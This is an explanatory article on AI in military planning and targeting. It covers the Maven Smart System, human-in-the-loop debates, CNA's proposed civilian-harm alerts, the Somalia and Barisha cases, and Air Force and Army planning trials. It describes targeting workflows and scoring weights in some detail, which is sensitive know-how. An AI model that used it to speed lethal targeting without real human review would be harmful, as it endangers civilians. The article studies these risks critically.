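# AI in military planning and targeting: whether it can reduce casualties, and where autonomous decisions become dangerous

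## What does AI do in military planning and targeting?

In military planning and targeting, artificial intelligence (AI) software picks out objects in images, combines reports from many sensors, proposes targets and suggests ways to attack them. Most of it is decision-support software, which recommends a target or an action to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

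*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when programmers relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train models on large datasets instead, which lets the systems use material that hand-written rules handled badly, such as drone video, radio traffic and social-media posts.

Several armed forces use such software in war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that Ukraine pools battlefield sensor data in programs called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which also produce recommendations. Israel has used systems called Lavender and Gospel in Gaza. The United States used its Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in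 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

### The targeting cycle, stage by stage

The targeting cycle is the sequence in which a military sets objectives, finds a target, checks and approves it, attacks, and assesses the result. To see where software is used in this cycle, suppose an enemy is firing rockets at an army's base from a truck-mounted launcher somewhere near a town.

A commander starts with an aim and some limits, such as stopping rocket fire within a week while keeping out of the hospital district. Staff officers then draw up courses of action, which are candidate plans for reaching the aim. They might propose hunting the launcher, bombing the depot that supplies it, or cutting the road between the two. People still set the aim and the limits, but Wood and colleagues describe decision-support systems that generate, evaluate and rank these plans, and language models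 that vendors advertise for drafting briefings.

Finding the launcher means searching more drone video and satellite pictures than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. The figure appears in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models search the images first and mark anything that looks like a launcher. Other software handles data fusion. For example, a radar track of a rocket, an intercepted call and a picture of a truck may all concern the same vehicle, and the software links them at one point on a map.

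Analysts then have to confirm that the vehicle is a launcher and not, say, a crane lorry. They determine its exact position and assess whether the law permits an attack. If it does, they nominate the launcher by adding it to a list of proposed targets. Staff also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike will cause. Klare writes that in the Iran campaign, commanders could use Maven to generate target lists by type, from radar stations to senior commanders, and to rank the entries by strategic importance. Ranking saves reading time, but it also influences which targets people look at first.

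A recommendation algorithm can also help choose what to fire by ranking the aircraft, ships and artillery within reach. In Iran, Maven proposed munitions and directions of attack as well. An authorized officer then approves or refuses the strike.

Many munitions fly to a set of coordinates. Others carry an image recogniser that keeps tracking a target a person has picked, even after jamming cuts the radio link, which is called "last mile targeting". A munition that picks the target itself is an autonomous weapon, but the difference between the two can be small. For example, if the target is a launcher that drives behind a barn and a similar truck comes out the other side, the recogniser may switch to the truck, which no person chose.

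After the strike, analysts use new images to judge whether the launcher was destroyed. According to Klare, Maven could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Errors in the damage assessment carry over into those lists. If a burnt-out decoy is mistaken for the launcher, the real launcher drops off the list and keeps firing.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. "Maven" now refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognise targets in images, while the "Maven Smart System" is the platform that displays those models' output alongside other information.

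US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of the platform from 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown. The user sees a map and live video, with yellow boxes around objects in the video that the vision models have flagged. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one of these objects, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack, and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to require eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that people used to spend about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest collecting data.

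The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps developed the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which build up from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The study draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on observation of one exercise. The practice targets did not return fire or have civilians living nearby. The comparison also measures output per person, and the general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, but an efficient cell can still get targets wrong.

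Claims about speed are less well supported. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster, and that language models had made it five times faster again. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which it calls ten times what was possible before. But the number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, and on target lists that planners may have drawn up long before, so the software probably doesn't account for the whole increase. CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, citing the people who validate the software's labels, but it gives no error rates.

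The platform has still spread quickly. More than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands under an agreement of 1 October, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Beyond targeting, Maven is now also used for logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

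Allies are buying it too. NATO (2026) announced that its version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. Poland signed a contract in November for every branch of its forces. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* puts the contract's value at about $300 million over five years. Some Europeans worry about depending on an American supplier in wartime. Palantir says the NATO system has no "kill switch" (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system as Europeans fear*).

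### Classifiers, optimisers and language models

Maven contains several kinds of AI that fail in different ways. Wood and colleagues argue that debates about "military AI" stall because critics take an objection to one kind of system and apply it to another kind that it doesn't fit.

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures and attaches a label to a new one. It does worse when the scene differs from its training data. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and that the developers improved it. The label also describes only appearance, which is harder to fix. A lorry full of rockets and a lorry full of drinking water can look identical from above, and better training on pictures of lorries will not help the classifier tell them apart. Some classifiers work on faces. Clearview AI, which says it has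 10 billion images, has offered its face-recognition system to Ukraine, though Wood and colleagues consider its reliability unclear.

An optimiser searches for the best option under criteria that someone has set. For example, software can rank the aircraft that could carry out a strike. Even if the optimiser works flawlessly, it can give a terrible answer when the criteria or the data are wrong. If a planner asks for the fastest strike and doesn't include harm to bystanders in the criteria, that harm will not affect the ranking.

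Maven uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. The first models it used came from Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon broke with the company over contract limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to other suppliers. Language models typically err by making fluent but false statements, which are harder to catch than errors in labeling images. An analyst can see at a glance that the system has wrongly marked a cow with a yellow box, but someone has to read all three hundred pages of source material to find an invented sentence in a summary of them.

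In practice these tools are used in sequence, so an error in one can carry through to the next. If a classifier mislabels a truck, an optimiser may choose a suitable missile for it, and a language model may write up the plan without noting any doubt. The first error may also come from outside the models. A preliminary US assessment of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, pointed to outdated intelligence maps.

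### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself but a person can interrupt it. Guns that defend ships against incoming missiles can run this way, since nobody could approve each burst in time. With humans out of the loop, no one has any part in the attack after the system is activated.

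Decision-support software has drawn less criticism than autonomous weapons because it keeps a human in the loop by definition. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, think the lighter criticism is a mistake. They read reports of Israel's practice in Gaza as showing that such systems now identify, select and nominate targets, which can displace human judgement from legally significant decisions even though a person still approves them.

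Human approval of a target can mean very different things. One officer might spend an hour with the raw video, ask for a second drone pass and remove the target from the list, while another sees only a coordinate, a label and a confidence score, and clicks to approve. Both officers are in the loop, but in the second case much of the decision was made by the people who chose the training data and set the score at which the software flags a building, and they may never see the target. Officers also review only the targets on the list, so a less harmful target that the software never flagged does not come up for approval.

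Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped Maven would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. In a cell of twenty people, each person would have 72 seconds per decision if all twenty did nothing else. The hourly figure is a goal rather than a measured rate. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

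More human intervention is not automatically safer, though. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. Terms like "human in the loop" describe who has the power to decide, not whether that person has the time, information and willingness to use it.

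### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law governing how wars are fought, puts three main tests to any attack, whatever software the attacker uses.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A drone crew watching two pickup trucks, one carrying a mortar team and the other a family, may attack only the first. Image classifiers can help the crew tell the trucks apart when the mortar is visible. They help much less when a person's status depends on conduct, since civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but a farmer carrying a shovel is still protected.

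The proportionality rule bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A sniper on the roof of a full apartment block is a lawful target, but bringing down the block to kill him would be unlawful, because dozens of deaths are excessive for one rifleman. Software can estimate how many people are inside, but the law gives no formula for "excessive", and reasonable commanders disagree about what counts.

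Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. For example, if an ammunition store is beside a market and waiting would do little military harm, the attacker should strike at night, after the traders have gone home, with the smallest bomb that will destroy the store. AI could make more precautions feasible by giving analysts time to check targets again, but it could also make that second check seem like a delay.

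### Whose deaths

The claim that AI can reduce casualties could refer to civilians, enemy combatants or a force's own soldiers. The law protects civilians, but it protects enemy combatants only if they surrender or are too wounded or sick to fight. Most armies count killing other enemy combatants as success. Commanders and voters at home care strongly about their own soldiers, and may accept considerable risk to strangers to bring those soldiers back alive.

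A tool can protect one of these groups and endanger another. If an optimiser is set to minimise losses among one's own infantry in taking a town, its plan may well be to flatten the town first. In the rocket launcher example, software that finds the launcher in two minutes instead of two hours protects the soldiers on the base and probably gets the launcher's crew killed, when they would otherwise have driven off. The result for the people in the farmhouse next to it depends on whether anyone used the time saved to check who was inside.

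## How could AI prevent the mistaken killing of civilians?

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) make the most developed argument that AI can spare civilians in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, written for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. They start with the ways armed forces kill civilians by mistake, then consider which of those mistakes software could catch. They think that crews under pressure overlook visible cues, and that software could detect those cues and warn the crew in time. Their claim is narrower than that of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued that robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

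### How forces kill civilians by mistake

CNA's method came from research on friendly fire. Its analysts used investigation reports, data from combat systems and press accounts to reconstruct incidents in which US forces shot at their own side. In one case from the Iraq war, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong place and hit civilians as well as friendly troops. CNA then studied civilian harm the same way. It examined shootings at checkpoints in Iraq, advised the international force in Afghanistan during the fighting from 2009, and later reviewed cases from Mosul, Raqqa, Somalia and the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen. By 2023 the collection held more than 2,000 incidents. CNA sorted them into 12 pathways to harm and judged that AI could at least partly block each pathway.

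The pathways fall under two main causes. In collateral damage, a force attacks a real military target and hurts civilians nearby. In misidentification, it attacks civilians because it mistakes them for the target. US commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that they were dealing with collateral damage, but CNA found misidentification in about half of the incidents there. The two causes need different remedies, because a smaller, more accurate bomb protects civilians near a real target but not a family whose car the crew has mistaken for a bomber's.

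Some misidentifications happen when someone misreads how people look or act, as when a driver fails to slow down at a checkpoint. Others happen when analysts attach correct information about a fighter to the wrong person. Collateral damage also has several causes, including undetected people inside a building, people who arrive late, bombs that miss, and stored ammunition that explodes. In most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, the people who decided to attack had not expected to harm any civilians. That is the main reason to think warnings could help, since a warning is much less useful to someone who already expects civilian deaths and has accepted them.

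There is some evidence from Afghanistan that better diagnosis of the causes of civilian harm saves lives, even without AI. Between 2006 and 2008, international forces tried to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. After CNA's analysis in 2009, commanders rewrote the guidance for air strikes and checkpoints, and harm fell by 20 percent within a year. Other factors may have contributed, since there was no comparison group and CNA was assessing the effect of its own advice. Some of the analysis's findings would have been hard to guess. Troops had stopped firing warning shots because a few had hit civilians, but casualties then rose overall because drivers had lost one of the few signals they could make out through the dust. Elsewhere, soldiers shone green lasers at approaching cars to make them stop, then opened fire when drivers took green to mean "go".

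The collection covers accidental, direct harm, so it can't show how often commanders knowingly accept civilian deaths. It also contains only incidents that somebody noticed. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024), a later CNA study, found that Pentagon assessments tend to undercount civilian harm. The missing cases probably include many strikes on closed buildings that left nobody to report the dead. If so, collateral damage accounts for a larger share than the figures suggest.

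### Four kinds of warning

Lewis and Ilachinski compared nine protective measures with 33 classes of AI application and identified four functions as promising places to start. Each would raise an alarm about an attack that people are already preparing, without proposing targets itself.

AI could alert drone crews when people walk or drive into the target area. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before they fire, and lose sight of the street around it. By the time a passer-by enters the narrow picture, it may be too late to call off the strike or steer the weapon away. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding. An object detector like Maven's could search the live video for any new person or vehicle near the target and alert the crew. It needs wide footage, so if the drone's only camera has already zoomed in, the detector will miss anyone outside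 the narrow view, just as the crew would. It also can't find people under a roof, and if a shepherd appears two seconds before impact, the alert will come too late to save him.

A second function would check whether the collateral damage estimate still holds. Days or weeks can pass between the estimate and the attack, and Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard tool for spotting what has changed since. Software could compare the pictures behind the estimate with the latest ones and mark the differences, such as three extra cars outside a house that has taken in relatives. Many differences will be trivial, such as moved shadows or market stalls, and an analyst who receives forty alerts like these will soon stop reading them. A more dangerous failure would occur if a family was already hiding in the cellar when staff made the estimate, because the old and new pictures would match and the software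 would raise no alert. Lewis and Ilachinski point to confirmed cases of families sheltering in buildings amid heavy fighting, in places where forces believed there were no civilians.

The swap alert is meant to catch cases where a drone crew starts following the wrong vehicle. Suppose a drone follows a fighter's white pickup into a covered market, and a plumber's white pickup drives out. The crew follows the plumber, and what the analysts correctly learned about the fighter now counts against the plumber. Software could compare the vehicle before and after each gap in the video and warn the crew when the two don't match. It might miss the swap if both trucks are the same make and colour. It also can't detect a change of driver, for example if the fighter got out in the market and lent the truck to his brother. Some swaps happen when one crew hands a target to another crew that is looking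 at a different spot. These are harder to catch because the software has to match images from different cameras and angles.

The last of the four would search imagery for protected symbols, such as the red cross and red crescent, and alert the operator or someone higher up. People miss these symbols because they are concentrating on a threat or looking through an infrared sensor, which shows colours poorly. Australian forces have tried such a recogniser in field experiments and found it useful, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, who give no figures. A recogniser that receives only infrared imagery will also have trouble with colours, and it may miss a torn or faded emblem even in daylight. After an alert, someone would still need to check whether the target is legally protected, since a hospital can lose its protection and fighters sometimes misuse the symbol.

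Errors by these functions tend to be less dangerous than errors by software that proposes targets, where a false detection can put a civilian on a target list. A false alarm usually causes some delay. A missed alarm leaves the crew no worse off than they would have been without the software, as long as they keep looking for themselves, but the tool could do harm if they start to treat the lack of an alarm as clearance to strike.

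Nobody knows how many lives the alarms would save. Lewis and Ilachinski don't estimate how many of the 2,000 incidents each one would have prevented, and they matched tools to causes by their own judgement. The alerts for new arrivals and changed surroundings address collateral damage, while the swap alert and the symbol recogniser would catch only some misidentifications. None of the four would help a crew that follows the right car all day but misunderstands what the driver is doing.

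### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul airport, a US drone struck a car whose driver the military mistook for a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. The driver was an aid worker whose organisation was registered with USAID, the US government's aid agency. The strike killed ten civilians, including children. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote about the case while the military was still investigating it. In their reading, US forces made two separate errors: they misjudged the driver from his appearance and behaviour, and then they missed the family in the courtyard where he had parked.

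The alert for new arrivals addresses the second error. A detector would have flagged the people in the courtyard, and Lewis and Ilachinski suggest having such an alert trigger an automatic pause, so that someone has to look again before the weapon is released. That might have saved the children, but the pause would have come late and would not have corrected the belief about the bomb. An officer who expects an explosion at a crowded airport may decide that a few deaths in a courtyard are the lesser evil.

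Lewis and Ilachinski also discuss a measure, outside their first four, for correcting the mistaken belief itself. Analysts build a "pattern of life", a record of where a suspect goes and when. The US military treated visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence against a person, but it had no equivalent process for places that suggest innocence. According to press reports, the car stopped at the aid organisation's office that day. Software with a map of such offices could have alerted analysts in time for them to telephone someone there. Of all the functions in the report, this one seems most likely to have prevented the attack, because it bears on the reason for it. It would have worked only if the office had been on the map, and even then the stop would not have proved innocence, since a bomber can also visit an aid office.

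It is also easy to identify, after a disaster, the warning that would have helped. To judge the tool fairly, someone would have to run it on the strikes that hit real bombers too, and count how many it would have delayed.

As in Kabul, most of the incidents CNA studied involved gaps in knowledge about the civilian environment, which it calls a "blind spot" for targeting. It traces the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz partly to a habit of looking only for signs of threat. In 2023 it described a remedy that USAID was then developing, a secure database in which aid groups could record hospitals, waterworks and offices in a format that military systems can read. USAID closed in 2025. Lewis and colleagues add that in many incidents somebody knew the detail that would have stopped the attack, but that information never reached the people carrying out the strike. Better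 image recognition doesn't solve that problem, but a shared database might.

### Software that checks for civilians nearby

Some tools of this kind are already on sale. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two that Palantir demonstrated in June 2025. The account of their abilities below comes from Palantir, whose engineers gave no error rates.

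The Collateral Concern Check looks for recorded civilian sites within a set radius of a proposed target. If staff propose a workshop as a target and set the radius at 300 metres, the search might return a clinic 200 metres to the north and a block of flats across the road. The check always searches the No Strike List, the US military's global register of certain civilian facilities. The customer decides which other data to search, how wide the radius is and how many times to repeat the check before an attack, so a commander in a hurry can choose one check with a small radius.

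The No Strike List can also be out of date, as Palantir's own engineers acknowledge. Lewis and Ilachinski give the example of a warehouse that has since become a religious centre. An empty search result looks the same whether no civilians live near the target or some do but nobody has recorded them.

Palantir's approach adds more recent sources. Phone locations, aid workers' reports and videos on social media can show where civilians are, but much of this material isn't organized into database fields, and no staff could read it all fast enough for a targeting cycle. Target Workbench, an application that the US Air Force uses, has optional AI tools that scan such material for signs of civilians. A user confirms or rejects each finding, and the confirmed ones can be included in the next radial search. One engineer said the tools also track civilians passing through an area, which is similar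 to the arrival alert that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed. The application is general-purpose, however. Palantir's product sheet, *Target Workbench* (2023), describes it as a place to attach locations, detections, photographs and documents to a target.

Phone data can undercount the people in an area. A district without electricity may show few active phones and still be full of people, and most children don't carry phones.

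Other software tries to improve collateral damage estimates. Lewis and Ilachinski found that the standard models assume civilians behave much as they do in peacetime, and that nobody corrects the models using the results of actual strikes. The estimates also tend to cover only harm from the blast. Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. An officer without a model knows that bombing it will cause a blackout, but can only guess how long the blackout will last. A simulation of the grid could estimate its length and show which hospitals and water pumps would lose power. Once the officer has that forecast, it is hard to argue afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable.

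But Geairon, a legal researcher, warns of an illusion of precision. People in a besieged city patch cables together and carry aid along back roads, and the databases don't include these repairs and routes. A model without this information can produce an exact-looking estimate of the damage that leaves out the worst of it.

### What happened in the field

No published field measurement from 2025 or 2026 shows any of these tools reducing civilian deaths. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a US defence official's claim that Maven provides a "better layer of protection" for civilians, but gives no figures to support it.

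The closest thing to a test comes from Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the periods before and after using records from Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

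These figures don't show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes. The change in the rate, from roughly nine of 64 strikes to a little over 30 of 153, is small for so few cases and could be due to chance. The rise in the number of strikes is much clearer, and more strikes can mean more deaths even if each one is somewhat safer.

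Another reason the count is a poor test of Lewis and Ilachinski's proposal is that the early Maven models found objects for analysts to look at, and nobody had set them up to warn of civilians. They also weren't good at finding objects. Bot Mutiny, citing figures from Katrina Manson's book on the project, puts their accuracy in unfamiliar terrain below 30 percent, and at times below 10. The Somali figures do count against the looser claim that better machine vision protects civilians by itself. If it did, one would expect some sign of it, and Shabibi found none.

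A case from Syria shows why detection alone may not protect civilians. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three people inside died and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

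The software had correctly detected a vehicle. Lewis and Ilachinski's arrival alert would use the same kind of detector, and at Barisha it might have drawn the same box around the same car. A crew might take that box as a reason to wait or as another target, depending on their orders and what they expect to see.

Better evidence will be hard to get as long as the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Airwars asked whether AI had contributed to a February 2024 strike that killed a young Iraqi, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A military spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found no indication that it had, but outsiders have no way to check this.

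### Large wars and the will to buy

In 2022 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, signed the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which built on work by his predecessors under the first Trump administration. It aimed to reduce harm to civilians in US operations and to respond better when harm occurs. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to develop training and doctrine. Austin wrote that the plan would suit a large war against an equal opponent as well as counterterrorism.

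David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he supports using tools that check for collateral damage in wars like Afghanistan, where aircraft struck a handful of targets a day. He doubts they would be as useful in a war with China, which could involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from any civilian. He would not use the tools to decide how to stop an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, and he expects China's missile commander to be in a deep bunker rather than a family home.

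He is right about ships and bunkers, but other targets in a large war are in cities, and the campaign against Iran included the strike on the school in Minab. A defence official speaking anonymously to the magazine argued that speed raises the risk to civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. Lewis and colleagues argue that a force can protect civilians without holding back, because the checks that protect them also help it hit the right target and avoid wasting munitions on the wrong one.

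A computer can easily run 10,000 radial searches in a day, but staff would have trouble reviewing the results. If one in ten searches finds a school or a clinic, staff have 1,000 cases to examine that day, and they will be tempted to shrink the radius. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, sees the same tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to find out who lives near a target.

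Lewis and Ilachinski's greatest doubt is whether militaries have the will to use AI to protect civilians. They found no sign that any armed forces buy equipment because it protects civilians. Militaries like to cite precision-guided bombs as protective, but they bought them to hit targets more effectively. When the US Air Force tested an AI tool for its targeting teams at Nellis Air Force Base in June 2025, the stated aims were to lighten the teams' mental load and speed up their work. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut much of the staff meant to carry out the 2022 plan.

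Strict rules on civilian harm can give commanders a selfish reason to want these tools. Planners told Deptula in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because the rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Under such rules, commanders can get a strike approved sooner if they have software that helps show a building is empty. When the rules loosen, as they did in Somalia in 2017, commanders lose much of that incentive.

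## Could better tactical planning spare soldiers and shorten wars?

Armed forces already want to keep their own soldiers alive, though they may need rules to push them towards tools that protect civilians. Supporters of AI planning argue that software can compare far more plans than a staff can, so commanders will order fewer attacks that were bound to go badly. Better plans may also help them win sooner. In trials, software has produced plans much faster than people, but nobody has yet shown that fewer soldiers die as a result.

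### How software writes and scores a plan

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a South Korean design that follows the steps of a human staff. A language model extracts the tasks and limits from the headquarters order. Other software splits digital maps into layers for roads, rivers, high ground and obstacles, then adds the weather and the enemy positions that scouts and sensors have found. Where nobody has seen the enemy, a model trained on enemy doctrine guesses the positions, for example by placing artillery behind a ridge, and the map shows these guesses as dashed lines. The system then generates plans for both sides, plays them against each other, and compares the friendly plans by chance of success, expected losses and reliability.

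*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a working program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency for one part of tactical planning. The program looks for where a defending battalion should put its platoons to stop 16 attacking platoons on Rådmansö, near Norrtälje. The map has 14 boxes where fighting can happen, and 16 defending platoons could occupy them in about two billion billion ways, too many for the program to try. Instead, it simulates 256 varied placements, makes new ones by moving a platoon or mixing two good placements, and keeps the best 256 as it goes. With ten platoons, it needs to simulate about 4,500 placements, which takes under eight minutes.

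In each simulated fight, a table from a US Army school gives both sides' losses based on their relative strength and the type of attack. Seven well-placed platoons were enough to stop the attackers, but good placements were rare. When the researchers sorted the seven-platoon placements into 51 groups of similar ones, only two groups contained a placement that stopped the attackers. A tired staff could easily miss both groups, which is the best argument for planning software.

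The program picks the placement with the lowest score, which is:

enemy strength that breaks through + 0.2 × own strength lost − 0.1 × enemy strength destroyed

Stopping one unit of the attackers' strength lowers the score by 1.1, because that unit no longer breaks through and also counts as destroyed. Losing one unit of the defenders' strength raises the score by 0.2. The formula therefore favours a plan that sacrifices up to 5.5 units of the defenders' strength to stop one more unit of the attackers'. Strength means fighting power, so a burnt-out tank counts the same whether or not its crew escaped.

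An invented example shows how much such weights matter. Suppose a battalion must take a bridge, and each plan's score is its chance of success in percentage points, minus a weight times the expected deaths. This time the plan with the highest score is chosen.

| Plan | Chance of success | Own deaths | Civilian deaths | Score: own deaths × 0.2 | Score: own deaths × 1 | Score: all deaths × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
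| Attack head-on | 90% | 40 | 0 | 82 | 50 | 50 |
| Go round through the woods | 75% | 15 | 0 | 72 | 60 | 60 |
| Shell the village, then attack | 90% | 10 | 60 | 88 | 80 | 20 |

If the commander has ruled out shelling, the head-on attack scores best when a soldier's life is given a weight of 0.2, and the woods plan scores best at a weight of 1. The two plans tie at 0.6. The ground, the enemy and the predictions are the same in each case, and only the weight that someone chose has changed. Shelling the village ranks first if the scoring leaves out civilian deaths and last if it includes them.

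A commander who sees only the winning plan may not notice that this choice was made for him. Schubert and colleagues suggest showing the best placement from each group of similar ones, so the commander can compare plans that really differ. Park and colleagues want the system to show in which phase of the battle a plan gains or loses its advantage.

### What the trials measured

The US Air Force has run the most prominent comparisons of AI and human planners in a series called DASH, held at its Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in Las Vegas. Software teams get a week or two to build a planning tool, and military staff work on the same kind of problem with and without it. After the first round, in summer 2025, the officer in charge told Breaking Defense that the machines made about as many errors as the humans.

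In the second round, staff and software chose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of the software proposing infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. Such a mistake could send a crew into defended airspace with a missile that can't find its target. The Department of War nonetheless described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both accounts can be true if the staff's plans had many faults too.

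In the third round, in September 2025, six companies and an in-house team worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made by hand. Planning by hand took about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) also lists reasons for caution, most of them from Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme. The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and outside their normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The winning company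 had also cleaned up all the data for its tool beforehand.

The comparison favors the machines because it sets the best tool's score, 97 percent, against the 48 percent typical of human work. A fairer test would give experienced planners familiar equipment and compare them with a tool chosen in advance. The software also handled only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in making an executable plan. The simulation largely left out weather, and Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that staff added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

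In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these tools in a two-week follow-up called MASH. One captain said in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that his team used to need up to an hour for a single tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. DefenseScoop reported that analysts were still reviewing the data.

These published results don't include estimates of how many aircrew would have survived. Evaluators call a plan viable if they think it could work, but one viable plan may still lead to more deaths than another.

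An older US Army experiment did count losses, though only in a computer game. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had GPT-4 models plan an attack across a river in a modified version of StarCraft II. They ran 50 simulations for each version of the system and compared the results with those of earlier AI methods and a human expert. The best version, which had received human feedback, scored 3.4 percent below the expert. But the language model's plans led to more friendly losses than any other method's, and the expert's led to the fewest.

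Goecks and Waytowich offer a plausible explanation. The language model gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the expert steered units throughout the battle. If so, the result reflects rigid orders more than poor planning. The scoring also obscured friendly losses. Each enemy unit destroyed added ten points and each friendly unit lost subtracted ten, so a plan could trade units one for one without lowering its score. The Army tried a newer version of the system in a large exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes the system's aim as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no figures for losses.

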